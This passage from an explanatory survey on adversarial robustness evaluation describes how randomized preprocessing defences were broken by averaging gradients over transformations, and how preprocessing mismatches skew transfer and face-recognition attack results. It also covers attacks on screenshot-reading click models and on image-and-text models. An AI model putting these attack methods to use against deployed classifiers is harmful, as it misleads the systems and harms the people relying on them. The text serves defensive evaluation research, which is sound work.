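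Xie and colleagues' results suggested that an attacker might not need to target all 12,528 arrangements at once, which they thought was computationally impossible. When they built Carlini and Wagner's attack against just 21 arrangements, accuracy with the random defence fell to 62.9%.

### Why these defences failed

The reply came within months. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the average result over the random transformations instead of the result for one of them. If $L$ is the loss and $t$ a random transformation, then

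$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big].$$

The gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker draws a few random sizes and positions, computes a gradient for each, and changes the picture in the average direction. A change that works for many random combinations of size and position will usually work for others too, so the attacker doesn't have to try all 12,528.

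For transformations without a usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues ran the real transformation when computing the network's answer, but computed the gradient as if the transformation had changed nothing. They could do this because a defence has to leave the picture looking much the same. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough to find an adversarial example over many steps.

Athalye and colleagues tested both defences on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target classes, which is harder than causing just any error. Accuracy fell to 0% for both. The attack on Xie and colleagues' defence used an L∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference, seven depended on making gradients hard to use, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

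*MissClick* (2026) raises the same question for newer models that look at a screenshot and choose where to click. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the success rate of its attack on one such model from 75% to below 21%. But the attack did not account for either step, and the paper says its results don't establish robustness against an attack that does.

Because of this history, RobustBench accepts fixed resizing and cropping but excludes random versions. Averaging gradients often works against these, but Croce and colleagues note that it isn't always enough, because an average over a few samples is still noisy. Halving the noise takes four times as many samples, so a fixed attack such as AutoAttack could make a random defence look stronger than it is.

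Randomness also changes what robust accuracy means. Suppose a network classifies an attacked picture correctly in 90% of runs. A single test will probably count the picture as robust, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness and are willing to lift the restriction if someone finds a reliable standard test.

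### Mismatched preprocessing in transfer tests

If the two networks in a transfer attack use different preprocessing, the result depends on the preprocessing as well as on the networks. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that many studies feed the attacked pictures into the target network without its usual preprocessing, or only resize them first.

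To measure the effect, Li and colleagues built attacks on a ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and tested them on a range of other networks. They used 5,000 photographs that all the networks classified correctly before the attack. Average accuracy under attack was 86.16% without each network's own preprocessing and 87.79% with it, so the share of successful attacks fell by about an eighth, from 13.84% to 12.21%.

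For a ResNet-50 target, Li and colleagues resized the attacked picture to 256 pixels and cropped it to 224. RobustBench mistakenly did the same to ImageNet-C pictures, which were already 224 by 224 pixels. Resizing and cropping a picture that is already this size is wrong in a study of array-level attacks, but realistic if the attacker uploads the picture as a file.

Current studies still often perturb the array rather than the original photograph. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), which compares many transfer attacks, resizes the 1,000 pictures commonly used in this field from 299 by 299 pixels to 224 by 224. It then applies a budget of 16/255, which therefore limits changes to the resized pictures rather than the originals.

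Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of preprocessing on face recognition by keeping the network the same. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, they altered 3,000 photographs of 300 people so that the network would no longer match them to other pictures of the same person. They varied the program that finds and crops the face, and separately the interpolation method.

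When the attacker and the system used the same face detector, the attacks almost always succeeded. When they used different detectors, the success rate fell to as low as 22%. The rate also depended on which side used which detector. One attack succeeded 66% of the time when the attacker used MTCNN and the system used OpenCV's detector, but 94% of the time when they swapped detectors. Changing the interpolation method made almost no difference.

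That last result may differ from the one-pixel experiment because Croft and colleagues used attacks that push the network's output as far from the original as they can, instead of stopping at the first success. Such attacks are more likely to survive a small disturbance. The large losses from different crops may not carry over to ImageNet-1K, where the centre crop is always in the same place. A face detector's crop depends on the picture, and the attacks shifted it slightly even when both sides used the same detector.

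Attackers who don't know the preprocessing can build the change against several versions at once, much as Athalye and colleagues did for random defences. In the MTCNN example, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90%. Attackers can also target one system. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) worked out the input resolution of deployed models that read both images and text, and used it to make pictures that fool one model but not another with different preprocessing. Attacks that assumed the generic 224 by 224 resizing transferred poorly or unpredictably.

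A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the attacker assumed the wrong crop or size. To find out how much the network itself contributes to the low rate, researchers have to repeat the test with matching preprocessing.

### What a benchmark score means for a deployed system

The ordinary ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of 0.00% on RobustBench, where the attacker knows the weights and can change the array directly. This result doesn't mean that anyone can fool a website that uses the model with a barely visible change. In Sitawarin and colleagues' experiment, an attacker who saw only the predicted class needed changes with an average L2 norm of 3.6 to fool an ordinary ResNet-18, well above the usual budget of 2.0, even with no preprocessing and 5,000 queries. Limiting queries would make this attack harder still, but an attacker who obtains the weights no longer needs the queries.

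A high robust accuracy doesn't guarantee safety against this attacker. With bilinear resizing, a model that is truly robust to changes of up to 4/255 in the preprocessed array is also robust to changes of that size in the file, but a published robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robustness. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and real attackers can make larger ones, such as rotating the photograph or adding a border that moves the object out of the centre crop.

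Robust accuracy is also an average over photographs that the attacker didn't choose. MIMIR's Swin-L has a robust accuracy of 59.68%. If an attacker can use any of five photographs, and success on each is independent, the chance that the network classifies all five correctly under attack is $0.5968^5$, or 7.6%.
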